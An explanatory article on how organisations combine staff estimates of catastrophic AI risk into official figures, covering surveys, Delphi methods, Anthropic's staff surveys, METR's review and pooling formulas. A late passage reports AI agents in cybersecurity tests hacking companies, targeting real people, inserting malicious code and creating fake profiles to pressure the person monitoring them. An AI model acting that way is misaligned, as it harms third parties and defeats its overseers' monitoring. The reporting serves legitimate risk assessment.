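# How Institutions Turn Staff Disagreement about Catastrophe Odds into an Official Position

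## What an official probability is and why staff disagree

Organisations that study, fund or regulate work on catastrophic risks often have to say how likely a catastrophe is, or act as if they knew. Their staff rarely agree on the number. An organisation's official position is what it states or acts on in its own name, as distinct from what its members believe, and there are several ways to derive that position from their beliefs. Doing so is hardest for existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

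Colleagues can differ widely in their estimates of catastrophe. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. One asked how likely it was that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended". Four respondents said they worked at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. They answered 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.06.

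Forty-four people replied, about 38% of those asked. Bensinger stressed that the answers were the views of individuals, not the official view of any organisation, and that people's opinions may have affected whether they replied. These four volunteers may not be typical of their colleagues. One of the two who answered 0.5 admitted to not having thought much about the probabilities, and the person who answered 0.35 called the answer very off the cuff, having not worked on AI for about four years. If these four had to agree on a figure for their employer to publish or base its grants on, what would the figure mean, and how would they reach it?

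### Credence, odds and calibration

Each of the four numbers is a credence, which is the probability a person assigns to a claim, interpreted as the odds at which they would bet either way. Someone with a credence of 0.06 would pay up to six cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and would sell the same ticket for anything above six cents. The Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, used this definition in 2022 when it published its own probabilities about AI. The bet serves only to define the number, since nobody could collect on a bet about human extinction.

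The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 0.5 gives odds of 1, a credence of 0.35 gives about 0.54, and a credence of 0.06 gives about 0.064. The highest and lowest of the four answers differ by a factor of nearly 16 in odds, compared with about 8 in probability. Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. If an observation is twice as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not, it should double a person's odds. So to move from 0.06 to 0.5, a person would need evidence about sixteen times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it is not. That is a lot of evidence, but a few good arguments or experiments could add up to it.

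Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If the person who said 0.06 is well calibrated and gives that probability to a hundred unrelated claims, about six should come true. Open Philanthropy has checked its staff's calibration on ordinary matters, such as whether a grantee would hire on schedule. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, counted 2,850 predictions attached to grants, of which staff had scored 743 as true or false. The organisation was reasonably well calibrated except on predictions made with over 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true, though there were just eight of these. The people who made the predictions usually scored them as well, which may have made the results look better than they should. Even so, a manager at Open Philanthropy could look up how often a colleague's 70% predictions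 had come true, whereas no such record exists for anyone's probability of existential catastrophe.

### Four meanings of an official figure

When an organisation publishes a probability, it may be giving its own best estimate, meaning the odds at which it would bet. This is the most natural reading and the most demanding one, since somebody has to be able to defend the number. Averaging the four answers gives between 30% and 35%, depending on the method, but the colleague who answered 6% has no reason to call the average the best estimate unless the other three opinions count as evidence about AI.

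The organisation may instead be reporting what its staff think. That claim is much easier to get right, because it is accurate if the organisation asked the right people and recorded their answers correctly. Open Philanthropy made a claim of this kind in 2023 when it stated that an internal panel's credences on a related question ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Such a statement doesn't commit anyone to a view about AI, so readers still have to work out what to believe.

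An official probability may also summarise the opinions of outside experts. For AI, the usual source is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people answered a question about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. One organisation could therefore say "experts put the risk at 5%" and another "experts put the risk at 16%" based on the same replies. Open Philanthropy's four respondents could all endorse either statement without changing their own views.

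Finally, the figure may be a number the organisation plans around, whether or not anyone there believes it exactly. The organisation then needs to know which side of some threshold the figure falls on. The clearest case is the Future Fund's 2022 announcement, which gave 15% as its "current position" on the chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can stand in for human labour across the economy, arrives by 2070. The fund offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved that number down to 7% or up to 35%, because changes of that size would have clear consequences for its work. Staff at Open Philanthropy disagreed widely enough to affect what a funder does. Of their four answers to Bensinger, one was below 7%, one was 35% and two were higher, though the comparison is only illustrative because Bensinger had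 asked a different question.

The same announcement shows how easily the meanings are confused. A footnote explained that the probabilities were those of one man, Nick Beckstead, chosen "for the sake of definiteness", and did not necessarily represent the views of the team or its funders. So a number that looked like an institution's best estimate was one person's credence, adopted to give a prize competition a baseline. The announcement was not dishonest, since the footnote disclosed this, but anyone who later quoted "the Future Fund's 15%" as the organisation's considered judgement would have been wrong.

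### Why these estimates are hard to reconcile

Staff also disagree about ordinary forecasts, but the outcome usually shows who was right. An existential catastrophe has no past cases to score forecasts against, and if one happens, nobody will be left to score them, or at least nobody able to act on the result. Older forecasts about the distant future don't help much either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for the track record of forecasts ten or more years out and found that forecasters had often worded them too vaguely to judge.

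So far, accuracy in predicting the next three years has not been a useful guide to whose forecasts about the next eighty to trust. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had 169 participants, some of them specialists and the others superforecasters, who are generalists selected for a strong record on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by then. It found that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. This could change as more questions resolve in 2030, but for now Open Philanthropy cannot use track records to decide which of its four colleagues to believe.

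Discussion also did little to change either side's views in that tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. The participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another. The researchers think this result would be puzzling if people weighed evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their existing beliefs when they are less likely to be proved wrong. In support, they point out that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. Colleagues who share a budget and have to settle on a position may do better than tournament entrants, but it would be rash to assume they will.

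The disagreements are also unusually large. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes AI experts whose probabilities of extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The odds differ by a factor of about 11 billion, and no plausible body of evidence would move a reasonable person from one to the other. Estimates vary this much partly because the question has no natural bounds. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is above ten thousand and below a few billion, but a probability can be as small as one likes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that their sharpest disagreement about severity was over how much probability to put on catastrophic outcomes.

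Because so little constrains these estimates, the form of the question can change them enormously. titotal cites an experiment that accompanied the tournament, in which members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100 when they answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the researchers first gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a funder that refuses to state an estimate still relies on an implicit one when it divides its money. But the experiment's results are a good reason to distrust any official figure that comes without the wording of the question.

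Sometimes people who seem to disagree are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) down to 10–20% (Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks), and warns that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe more broadly. Estimates also depend on whether they assume that AGI arrives. A person who thinks there is an even chance of AGI by 2070, and a 15% chance of catastrophe if it comes, could honestly report 15%, which assumes AGI, or 7.5%, which includes the chance that it doesn't arrive by then.

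Bensinger's respondents interpreted the question differently even though they all saw the same wording. One of the two Open Philanthropy staff who answered 0.5 was counting futures in which human preferences turn out to be too incoherent for any AI to satisfy, and doubted whether the question was meant to include them. A respondent at another institute also answered 0.5 but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the number would be more like 15%. Bensinger's other question was about the same loss of value, but as a result of humanity not doing enough technical research on AI safety. The two Open Philanthropy staff who had answered 0.5 answered 0.2 and 0.15 to this one, their colleague at 0.35 answered 0.25, and the one at 0.06 answered 0.05. The range narrowed, and the person who had been in the middle gave the highest answer of the four, so who appeared most pessimistic depended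 on the question.

Estimates also vary by employer. On the question about deployers' intentions, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer gave an average of 0.8, and the six who named OpenAI, the AI company, gave about 0.2. These samples are tiny, but such a pattern is unsurprising, since people choose employers partly for their views and employers choose people in the same way. Audiences are self-selected too. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer before the talk was around 50%, ten times the figure from the survey of AI researchers. The paper attributes this partly to who chose to attend, though the wording also differed slightly and AI had advanced in the two years between. Colleagues also influence one another once they work together. titotal describes how a prominent thinker's guess of 5% can become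 the moderate position in a community simply because everyone has heard it. An average of staff opinion therefore partly reflects hiring and office conversation, and close agreement among staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What divides the experts

Most surveys measure how much people disagree but not why. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out why with a questionnaire emailed to 1,090 people in machine learning and AI safety, of whom 111 (about 10%) responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and their familiarity with ideas from machine learning and the AI safety literature.

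The answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that humans could switch them off and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. If this is right, colleagues who put the odds at 0.06 and 0.5 may have different pictures of what an AI system is, rather than different ways of weighing the same evidence. Several of their other opinions will follow from those pictures.

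Field attributes much of the scepticism to unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. About 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already find the worry convincing are the most likely to read up on it, so their concern may explain their knowledge rather than the reverse. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was also weak, at 0.23. And when Field gave respondents one of four versions of a short text, three of which warned about AI or other technologies, their opinions hardly changed.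 Unfamiliarity is even less likely to explain scepticism at a funder whose staff discuss these ideas for a living.

The survey measured agreement with statements, which may not track the probabilities respondents would give. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are compatible. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 6% might well think that colleagues who put it at 50% are exaggerating, and also that a 6% chance of losing most of the future's value deserves a great deal of money and attention.

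An institution whose staff disagree can collect their judgements more carefully, pool them into a single number, or break the question into steps and combine the estimates for each. Some organisations publish a range, and others give more weight to certain people. An institution can also state only what a decision requires, or negotiate a common text and record the dissents.

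## Collecting judgements from staff

How an organisation asks its staff for estimates can matter as much as how it combines them. The organisation has to word the question, decide which answers people may give, and choose whether colleagues see one another's replies or talk before replying. Averaging can't correct a bad choice among these, because it uses only the answers staff give.

The order of discussion is easy to get wrong. The four Open Philanthropy staff in Bensinger's survey answered in writing. If they had met instead, and their director had spoken first and said 50%, the colleague who answered 6% might have said 20% out of politeness or to avoid a long argument. The average would then have risen from about 35% to about 39%, and the range would have narrowed by a third, though nobody had learned anything about AI. The others would also have missed that colleague's reasons for thinking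 the risk is small, which may be the most useful thing they could have heard.

Anonymity makes it easier for staff to disagree with whoever sets their pay, but a reader who sees only a list of numbers can't tell which came from people who had given the matter little thought, like one of the respondents who answered 0.5. In a team of four, colleagues will probably recognise each other's arguments anyway. One compromise is for somebody outside the team to know who wrote what, and to pass on each person's reasons and how much work they have done on the subject, without their names.

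Unlike written polls, discussion also lets people discover that they have read the question differently, as Bensinger's respondents had. The procedures below try to get that benefit without letting the first speaker sway the others.

### The Delphi method and private second estimates

In the Delphi method, a facilitator first drafts the question, defines the outcome and the time frame, and tests the wording on a few people to see how they interpret it. Each member of the group then sends in an estimate with reasons, without seeing anyone else's. The facilitator sends the group a summary, usually the median and the spread or a chart of all the answers, along with the reasons but not the names. Everyone then estimates again and can change their answer or keep it. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the facilitator reports the final distribution. How to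 turn that distribution into a single number is a separate decision.

At Open Philanthropy, a first round would probably have revealed that one of the people who answered 0.5 was counting futures that the question may not have been meant to include. The facilitator could then have clarified the question, which would have removed part of the disagreement before the second round. The colleague who answered 0.06 could have argued their case in writing, and the others would have had to judge it on its merits.

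When answers converge in later rounds, it is hard to tell why. People who move towards the median may have read a good argument or may just dislike being outliers, and the summary shows them where most answers lie. It helps to ask them why they moved. If they can't say, the spread of answers in the first round probably reflects the group's beliefs better than the spread in the last.

A quicker variant, often called estimate-talk-estimate, replaces the written exchange with a meeting. Everyone writes down an estimate alone, the facilitator shows all of them, and the group discusses the differences, preferably hearing first from the people with the highest and lowest numbers. Each person then writes a second estimate in private, and only the second estimates count. Rank and eloquence have some influence in the meeting, but someone who gave up arguing can still write down the probability they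 believe. Four colleagues could do this in an afternoon, while three written rounds usually take weeks.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. They did this once assuming nobody would take new precautions and once assuming "pragmatic" ones. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of an existential catastrophe.

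Between rounds, the experts saw histograms of everyone's answers and read one another's anonymous comments. The researchers also pre-filled each expert's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easiest to leave answers unchanged, so the final spread may overstate how firmly the experts held their views.

If nobody took new precautions, the average probability of catastrophic harm in the final results was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%. With pragmatic precautions, that figure fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

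These numbers depend on where the researchers drew the lines between levels. After a pilot test, they raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The level below still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion belonged to neither. The researchers warn that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks across the 10% mark. The rankings also depended on how the question was asked. Overreliance on AI came eighth when the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the whole list, but only twentieth by rated severity. The harm scale covered only harm to people and institutions, so even after three rounds it was unclear what the experts were rating when they assessed harm to AI systems themselves. The researchers left that risk out of their main charts.

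Besides severity, the experts rated on five-point scales how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. The researchers declared a consensus when at least 90% of answers fell within a point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. By this rule, the experts agreed on 81% of the cases with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale itself may explain part of the difference, because anyone who would have gone beyond the top answer had to choose it. Still, an institution that uses this method should expect its staff to agree on the clear cases first and to remain divided over the intermediate ones, which are the cases where it most needs help.

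The researchers regard the remaining disagreements about vulnerability as mostly factual, so better evidence could in principle reduce them. Those about responsibility are mostly about values, such as whether companies that supply computing power should answer for what other people's AI agents do. More rounds of estimates won't resolve that kind of question, so somebody has to decide it.

The researchers applied no consensus rule for severity and published the average distributions. Disagreement was greater over risks with no historical frequencies, such as misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power. Many respondents had put themselves forward, and may be more worried than experts in general. A staff poll has less of this problem if everyone has to answer.

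### Eight weeks of argument

People may need more than written comments to change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk (nine superforecasters and two specialists) and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the same philanthropic circles had recommended the concerned participants.

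The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.10%, and the concerned group's was 25%. At the end, they were 0.12% and 20%. Measured in odds, the gap fell from a factor of about 330 to about 210. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

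The researchers considered several explanations for why such gaps persist. One was that people don't try hard enough or don't understand the other side. The researchers found moderate evidence against this, since participants had put in many hours and could summarise the opposing arguments well.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the groups expected different things from the next few years. To test this, the participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. For example, a person at 25% might see a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. Their estimate would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. (The weighted average is still 25%.) One of the best cruxes was whether ARC Evals, the testing organisation now called METR, would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain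 abilities to operate independently. For a typical pair of opponents, the researchers expected the answer to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement therefore did not come from different expectations about the years before 2030.

The two groups disagreed about longer-term questions: how long AI would take to far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every last human would remain difficult, and how well society would respond. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning about the future. The concerned group gave such reasoning more weight and started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives. For both groups, one of the more informative cruxes was whether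 their own peers would change their minds. The researchers think this is mainly because a peer's change of mind would suggest new information.

The gap was far smaller on a broader question, which asked about the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%, a difference in odds of a factor of about 1.6. The two groups could still disagree sharply about extinction while giving these answers, because the question covers so much more. But much of the apparent dispute over whether AI is dangerous may have been about how soon the damage would come and whether anyone would survive it.

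Unlike colleagues in an institution, these participants were picked because they disagreed, and they didn't have to agree on anything at the end. Even so, the study is a reason not to spend another two months in meetings hoping that a team split between 0.06 and 0.5 will converge. It may be more productive to look for a question on which the team differs less, provided the answer would help with the decision at hand. For example, a funder choosing between projects that would produce results within ten years gains little from knowing that its staff agree about the next thousand years.

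### Anthropic's surveys and the majority rule

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has repeatedly used staff opinions to support an official position on risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. One threshold in 2025 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. AI that does AI research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working. Staff judged this capability rather than the likelihood of a catastrophe, but their answers fed into a published rating of catastrophic risk.

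For earlier models, Anthropic could point to research tasks that the models failed. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, roughly reached the scores that the company had set in advance as cutoffs for ruling the threshold out. So 18 members of technical staff, most of them among the 30 heaviest users of the company's coding tool, each spent over two hours trying the model on their own research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model gives two conditions for ruling the threshold out. Fewer than half of the participants had to believe that the model could completely automate a junior researcher, and their median estimate of its effect on their productivity had to be less than a threefold increase. None of the 18 thought that the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median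 estimate was that it doubled their productivity.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a model could pass this test and still have a large chance of being over the threshold. He argued that if a quarter of the staff thought it could replace a junior researcher, that would be a lot of evidence that it might. Suppose eight of the 18 had been certain that the model could do the job and the other ten had put the chance at 40%. The average credence would have been 67%, but the model would still have passed the staff vote. A majority rule counts a narrow doubt the same as a firm denial. It also treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad, which makes little sense for a warning system, because missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than adding safeguards too early.

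Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic that the model was very likely below the threshold, but based this mostly on other evidence, such as METR's tests and the model's similarity to earlier ones. Greenblatt also proposed that Anthropic publish the exact questions, make sure staff had used the model for more than a week or two, and lower the share of votes that counts as a warning.

### Sixteen people, none above 50%

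When Anthropic assessed the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, most of its automated tests were no longer informative because the model did too well on them. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for the model that its determination rested primarily on a staff survey. This time it surveyed 16 people and deliberately included some who were not heavy users, because enthusiasts may do work that is unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

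The main question was whether Anthropic could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months by improving its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on a computer). Eleven people thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of those last five had also given answers that fit poorly with that view, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It published the result that 0 of 16 thought the model could become such a replacement.

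Anthropic had set no passing mark for this survey, saying only that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company. Under a rule that treated a quarter of the votes as a warning, the first answers would have triggered a warning, since five of 16 is 31%. If Anthropic was right that the five had misread the question or reconsidered, this would have been a false alarm. That possibility is a fair argument against setting the bar very low, and also for writing a clearer question.

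In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model was in a "gray zone" and that the argument for ruling out that it had crossed the threshold was more tenuous than for any previous model. As a precaution, it also prepared the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if the model had crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, sounded firmer. It rated the risk of a catastrophe through automated research as "very low". Its summary of the survey stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined" and left out their first answers.

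The lowest answer on the survey form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". People would tick this box whether they put the chance at 1% or 49%, so if all 16 ticked it, their average credence could be anywhere from zero to just below 50%. In the first set of answers, eleven people were below 50% and five were above it, so the average could be anywhere between about 16% and 66%. The follow-up conversations lowered both ends of that range, but the upper end was still far from "very low".

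Anthropic based its rating on the model's limited capabilities. That reasoning was sound only if there was little chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, and the survey could not establish that. Anthropic could in principle have had other reasons for the rating, since a model with that ability would not necessarily cause a catastrophe.

### METR's review

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined this part of the February report with access to the survey questions and some other unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support the rating. One of METR's main complaints was the 50% floor.

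METR also thought the wording might have steered people towards reassuring answers. The form's title referred to ASL-4, the next of Anthropic's safety levels, and staff read in the opening lines that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, and it rated the possible steering as a minor issue. These cues may well have had little effect on Anthropic's engineers. But respondents could see which answer would let the release go ahead without extra requirements, and many presumably wanted it to.

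The follow-up conversations had a similar problem. Anthropic went back only to people whose answers implied a higher risk, so corrections could move the count in only one direction. If five people had misread the question or answered too hastily, some of the eleven others may have too, but nobody asked them. METR noted that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no reason in Anthropic's summaries to think the pressure had been strong in this case, and it rated the problem as minor.

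One of the five never gave the answer that Anthropic counted. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It suggested that an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. If the participant who did not directly answer was certain that the model met the threshold, the average credence could have been as high as 53%. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

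METR's own randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity also made it doubt that people give well-calibrated answers about AI's effect on their work. It was especially sceptical that they could judge how much better a new model might become with improved tools. It also pointed out that the survey covered the wrong thing, or at least too little, because AI could speed up research dramatically without completely replacing any researcher. For instance, AI could run all the experiments while people chose the direction.

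The METR review recommended simple fixes. Anthropic could add an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or let people write any percentage. It could also survey more people, use neutral wording, and report how long each participant had used the model. METR also suggested tracking indicators that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on AI research. The first change would take almost no effort, and it would have shown whether the 16 were closer to 1% or to 49%.

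METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had found no sign of the relevant abilities, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a field of research that could be dangerous. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, but it did not do so or ask for redactions.

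### From a survey to an officer's judgement

By the time METR's review came out, Anthropic had changed both the threshold and how it judged whether a model had reached it. The new threshold was the ability to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or to accelerate AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a survey of 18 staff about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. The company suspected these numbers would fall after a "clarifying dialogue", as they had the previous time, but it published the original answers without holding one. This was an improvement because readers could see the disagreement and interpret it themselves.

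Anthropic now based its conclusion chiefly on the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, rather than on the survey. The officer had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic described this as an informed decision whose basis was "inherently difficult" to make legible to outsiders, and supported it with examples of the model's mistakes. A well-informed person can weigh things that a form misses, including which colleagues know what they are talking about. But METR could criticise the February survey only because there were questions and answers to look at. An officer's overall impression gives outsiders much less to check, and the public learns the staff's views through one person's interpretation of them.

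Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. In coverage of the report, the evidence on automated research is mostly about performance. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well AI can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. An account carried by the brokerage site Webull adds that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This kind of evidence still depends partly on staff opinion, because somebody has to judge how slow the work would have been without AI. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models.

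It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's official risk rating for automated research changed, because the February report described the risk in two ways. Its summary table called the risk "very low", but elsewhere the report called it "low for the time being". The August rating was "low". One reading of the new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), treats this as no change, and Anthropic later wrote that it continued to assess the risk as low. Compared with the February table, however, the rating had risen one step. Stating the ratings as percentages would avoid this confusion.

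Anthropic openly raised its rating for the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It had still called this risk very low in its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 earlier in the summer. At the end of July, news broke that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during tests of their cybersecurity skills. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Mythos 5 had also targeted real people and organisations during such a test. According to an oversight letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake profiles to pressure the person monitoring it. Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "increased uncertainty" after these disclosures.

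In the August report Anthropic argued in steps that its models were unlikely to be seriously misaligned or able to hide it, and that it would probably catch serious harm in time. As Mowshowitz recounts it, these steps led to a rating of "very low", which the company raised to "low" to allow for uncertainty. This adjustment is sensible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an argument puts a risk at 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed and the true risk is 10%. The overall probability is then about 0.6%, six times the argument's own estimate. But a reader who sees only "low" can't tell how much of the rating reflects the estimated danger and how much reflects doubt about the argument. Some institutions separate the two by publishing a confidence level, which rates how well founded a judgement is, next to the probability.

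Mowshowitz agreed with the higher rating but doubted several of the steps, especially Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if its models misbehaved. The company had discovered the hacking incidents in its own tests only when it reviewed old records after similar trouble at OpenAI. If so, its staff could not have taken the incidents into account in February, however carefully anyone had worded the questions.

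## Combining several probabilities into one

An organisation that wants to combine its staff's estimates into one number can choose from several formulas, which can give different results. For the four Open Philanthropy staff who answered 0.5, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.06, the common formulas give results from 22% to 42.5%. The Future Fund had named 35% as a level that would have clear consequences for its work, so a funder in its position could end up above or below its own threshold depending on which formula it used.

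### Four formulas

Linear pooling means taking the average. The four answers add up to 1.41, so their average is 1.41 / 4 = 0.3525, or about 35%. An organisation can also give people unequal weights that add up to 1, for instance because some have better track records.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or halfway between the two middle answers if there is an even number of them. Here the middle answers are 0.35 and 0.5, so the median is 0.425. It would still be 0.425 if the colleague who answered 0.06 had said one in a million.

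Geometric pooling starts from the odds, which for the four answers are 1, 1, 0.538 and 0.064. Their product is 0.0344, and its fourth root (because there are four people) is 0.431. Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the pooled odds gives a probability of 0.431 / 1.431 = 0.30. Forecasters often call this averaging the log odds, because it gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back. On a log-odds scale, the step from 1% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 50% to 9%, so very low answers lower the geometric pool much more than the average.

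Extremizing adjusts a pooled probability by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 1.5, the odds of 0.431 become 0.283, a probability of 22%. Odds above 1 grow and odds below 1 shrink, so the probability moves further from 50%. The same power would turn a pooled 70% into 78%.

The table shows the four results, and what they would have been if the lowest answer had been 0.6% instead of 6%.

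| Rule | Pooled figure | If the lowest answer were 0.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Linear pool | 35.3% | 33.9% |
| Geometric pool | 30.1% | 19.3% |
| Geometric pool, odds to the power 1.5 | 22.0% | 10.4% |

### When extremizing makes sense

Publishing 22% when three of the four people said 35% or more can be justified because each person may hold only part of the evidence. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine a panel of climate experts who all give an event a probability of 0.9, each because of private information that the others lack. Together they know more than any one of them, so the panel's figure should be above 0.9. If separate evidence had led them all to 0.1, the panel's figure should be below 0.1.

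Suppose everyone starts from the same prior, the probability they held before looking at their own evidence, and their evidence is entirely separate. Each person's evidence multiplies the starting odds by some factor, and the group's odds should be the starting odds multiplied by all the factors. If the prior was 50%, the starting odds were 1, so the group's odds are the product of everyone's odds. For the four staff, that product is 0.0344, or a probability of 3.3%. Raising the geometric pool's odds to the power of four gives the same result. Extremizing with a power between one and four is a compromise for people whose evidence partly overlaps.

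All of this depends on the prior, and 50% is a strange prior for an existential catastrophe. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts with independent evidence both say 25%. If they started from 50%, each found evidence of three to one against the event, and the combined figure should be 10%. If they started from 10%, each found evidence of three to one in favour, and the combined figure should be 50%. Extremizing in the usual way would lower the figure below 25% in both cases.

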